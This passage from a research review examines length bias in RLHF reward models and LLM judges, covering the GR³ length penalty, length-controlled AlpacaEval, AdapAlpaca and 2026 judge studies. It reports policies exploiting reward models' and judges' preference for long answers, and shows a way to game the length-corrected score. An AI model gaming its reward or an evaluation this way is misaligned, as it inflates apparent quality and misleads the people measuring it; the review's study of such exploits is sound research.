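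When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts in the retest, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on general requests and longer ones on maths problems. In most of these cases the bias was larger than before the correction. GRPO and picking the best of several answers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look much better than it was. For one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

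### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A penalty that subtracts length gives a bad answer the same bonus for being short as a good one. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing less, whatever happens to quality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this with a method they call GR³, which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

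R × 1/(1 + α · len/average len)

The average is over the answers sampled for the same prompt, so a long answer is penalized less when the question needs one. R lies between 0 and 1, and α was 0.33. Shortening an answer raises the adjusted reward mainly when the answer is already good. Halving an answer of average length raises the reward from 0.68 to 0.77 if R is 0.9, but only from 0.075 to 0.086 if R is 0.1.

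This protection is weaker when all the answers in a group are about equally bad, because GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their spread, which magnifies small differences due to length. Li and colleagues choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never counts as below average.

They trained two Qwen3 chat models with and without the factor. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge:

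| Score (average tokens) | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, plain GRPO improved the 8B model almost as much as GR³ did but doubled the length of its answers. GR³ added almost no length, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain its slightly better result. The reward model was again Skywork-Llama-8B, which tends to give lower scores to long maths solutions, but this evidently did not stop plain GRPO from making chat answers much longer.

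These results partly agree with those of Lamparth and colleagues, since both teams found that subtracting length from the reward can do harm. When Li and colleagues tried such penalties, the policy quickly shortened its answers, and its task reward suffered at every penalty strength. It is less clear whether multiplying avoids the side effects, because neither chat benchmark measures how well a policy's confidence matches its accuracy or tests recall of facts as TriviaQA does.

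GR³ also did well when the reward came from checking the final answer, which left no learned preference for length to exploit. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 52.4% to 60.1% while cutting its average output from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Plain GRPO reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens.

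## Do AI judges favour long answers, and can scores be corrected?

Singhal and colleagues used LLM judges to measure win rates, as did most researchers who later tried to control length. The longest-of-eight comparison suggests that the 2023 judges did not rate answers on length alone, but some preference for long answers could still have inflated the length-only policy's wins over the SFT model.

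AI judges' preference for long answers is unlikely to explain why the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, because the length-only answers were about half as long as the learned reward's answers on WebGPT and nearly the same length on the other two datasets.

Any bias in the judges also matters for much of the research that followed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) pointed out that many papers on preference training reported results mainly or only from benchmarks with LLM judges.

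### Early evidence

An early and often repeated figure comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned Llama-13B on various instruction datasets and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Across these models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer.

The number of unique tokens is not quite the same as length, since repeating a sentence makes a response longer without adding new ones. The models also differed in much besides length. The one trained on ShareGPT conversations won 70.5% of its comparisons, and the one trained on step-by-step reasoning problems won 6.0%. Nobody would expect those two to be equally good at open-ended requests. The team did not believe GPT-4 was merely counting unique tokens.

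They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model had a higher win rate with the AI judge than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%). Human raters, however, found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval sends 805 instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The developers did not control for length at first because people in their data had a preference for long answers similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

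Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice between a tested model m and the baseline b on instruction x:

P(judge prefers m) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
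- Δ is how much longer m's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ sets how strongly length affects the choice. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms set how much that difficulty affects each model's chances.

The corrected win rate sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

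100 × average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

If two models' answers differ only in length and φ = 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 when the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The expected raw win rate on such comparisons is σ(0.61), or 65%, and the corrected win rate is σ(0), or 50%. Doubling the extra length would raise the raw win rate only to 68%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could while still answering the question.

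| Win rate, concise → verbose | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points and its corrected score by 10. Mixtral's corrected score hardly moved, but Claude 2.1's still rose 12 points when the prompt asked for verbose answers instead of concise ones. The regression may have failed to remove some of the length bias in Claude 2.1's score, or the fuller answers may have been better.

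The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters could also favour long answers, so the closer match suggests that the GPT-4 Turbo judge rewarded length more than they did. Proprietary models with short answers gained most, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rising 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some had exploited the judge's preference for length.

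The corrected score can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 12.2%.

Researchers soon used the corrected score as a main result. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combined several changes to DPO, including dividing the implicit reward by the answer's length, and raised Llama-3-8B's corrected win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%. Taken literally, that score puts a model with eight billion parameters slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Lambert argues that no small model of that period could beat GPT-4 across a comprehensive set of tests. If he is right, scores can still be inflated in other ways after the effect of length is removed.

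### Does the correction remove something useful?

A longer answer may contain more facts, and setting the length term to zero can remove the credit for those as well. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

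D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. It usually rises with length, but repeating text adds nothing to it.

They tested this by changing GPT-4 Turbo's answers and having the same model judge them against the originals. Answers repeated three times, which added length but no information, lost to the originals more often than they won. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. But when the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The judge evidently rewarded added content rather than length itself.

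Hu and colleagues then asked people to vote on the same comparisons. The last row of the table is for a prompt that asked for answers to be relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| Win rate over ordinary GPT-4 Turbo answers | Human votes | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

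The corrected scores are much further from the human votes than the raw scores are. Some of that gap is intended, because the correction estimates which answer people would choose if both were the same length, and the voters saw answers of different lengths. The gap in the last row is harder to justify, because the corrected score shows no improvement even though people preferred these answers two times out of three and the prompt had asked for more than length.

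The raw judge also favoured concise answers slightly more than people did, the opposite of what a length bias would produce. This seems to conflict with the Arena result, where removing the effect of length improved agreement with people. The results possibly differ because Hu and colleagues compared one model with itself under different prompts, so the extra length was mostly content that the prompt had asked for. Different models on a leaderboard may give long answers for worse reasons.

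Their own remedy, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline instead of the score. They had GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared each tested answer with a reference from its own band. The judge's win rates then came within 1.2 points of the human ones for all three prompts. They acknowledge that forcing a reference answer to a set length can make it worse.

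They used AdapAlpaca to ask how much of DPO's measured benefit comes from length, which is close to the question that Singhal and colleagues had asked about PPO. DPO had made the answers of the Tülu 2 models about 40% longer:

| Gain in win rate from DPO | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 4.7 points | 6.5 points | 8.3 points |
| AdapAlpaca, matched for length | 3.2 points | 5.1 points | 7.0 points |

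Between 68% and 84% of the gain survived. These percentages are rough because the two rows use different reference answers, but length seems to explain only a minority of the improvement in these models.

More information is not always better either, and entropy doesn't measure whether the reader needed it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a bias towards informative answers separately from length bias, in models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. Their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing when the researchers raised that share to half. A judge can therefore be biased towards information as well as length, and matching answers for length would not remove the bias towards information.

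### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested some of the same judges for length bias in different ways:

- Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.
- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench, a set of answers to conversational questions.
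- Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured how much more often judges chose the longer answer than human annotators did, on 2,205 pairs in seven languages.

| Judge | Soumik (−1 to 1) | Norman and colleagues (correlation) | Mikhailov and colleagues (excess over people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +2.8 points |
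| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | +6.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.010 | +11.3 points |

The studies disagree about which judges are most biased. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers in Soumik's test and towards longer ones in the multilingual comparison, although its score of −0.12 in Soumik's test could be chance, since there were only 50 pairs. The disagreement may reflect the difference between padding and real answers. On 25 other pairs, whose shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, each of Soumik's five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

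Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none had a correlation with length above 0.011. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they used only one set of judging instructions. They also switched off the judges' built-in reasoning.

There are reasons to doubt that the bias has almost gone. GPT-4o is one of the oldest judges in the sample, yet its correlation was only 0.003, about the same as that of many of the newest. It appeared only about six months after the GPT-4 Turbo version whose raw AlpacaEval score had moved by 41 points. If people somewhat prefer longer answers, a judge that agrees with them should have a clearly positive correlation, so the measure may be insensitive.

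Comparing judges with people is more informative, because it doesn't assume that judges should have no preference for length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, so people shared most of the preference. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but when one answer was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often. When the annotator called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Only one person labelled each pair, and longer answers also differed in content, so these figures can't isolate the effect of verbosity. GPT-5 was an exception in English, where it chose longer answers less often than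 people did, though it chose them more often on average across the seven languages.

Length can outweigh content for some judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

A biased judge can still rank models correctly. The audio models tested in *AudioJudge* (2025) preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal, yet their rankings of whole systems were accurate, with a correlation above 0.9. This was possible because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour particular systems. When a preference-trained model is compared with the model it started from, the bias does favour the trained model, because its answers are usually longer.

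Length may no longer be the largest bias of this kind. Soumik gave five judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings and lists. Four strongly preferred the Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs. Correcting for length does not remove this bias, although Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features in the same way.

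### When people prefer longer answers

In his textbook, Lambert attributes the growth in length partly to user preferences. Arena votes suggest that people often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, and RLHF trains models to match the average preference. His example of length done well is Starling Beta, a March 2024 model that its developers trained from an existing chat model using a reward model and PPO. It climbed ten places in Arena as its answers grew longer, and Lambert thinks the extra length helped the people who voted. The training changed other things too, so this one case doesn't establish how much of the rise was due to length.

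Lambert criticises models trained mainly for what he calls chattiness, which includes length, heavy formatting and emojis. Many of them made large gains on benchmarks with LLM judges but much smaller ones in Arena, and some got worse at mathematics or coding. He cites the Llama 3 Instruct models as an example of success without long answers. They scored very well in Arena, and he describes them as more succinct than other models of their time.

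Human votes are also an imperfect standard for correcting a judge. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. Someone who checked the facts or had to use the answer might choose differently.
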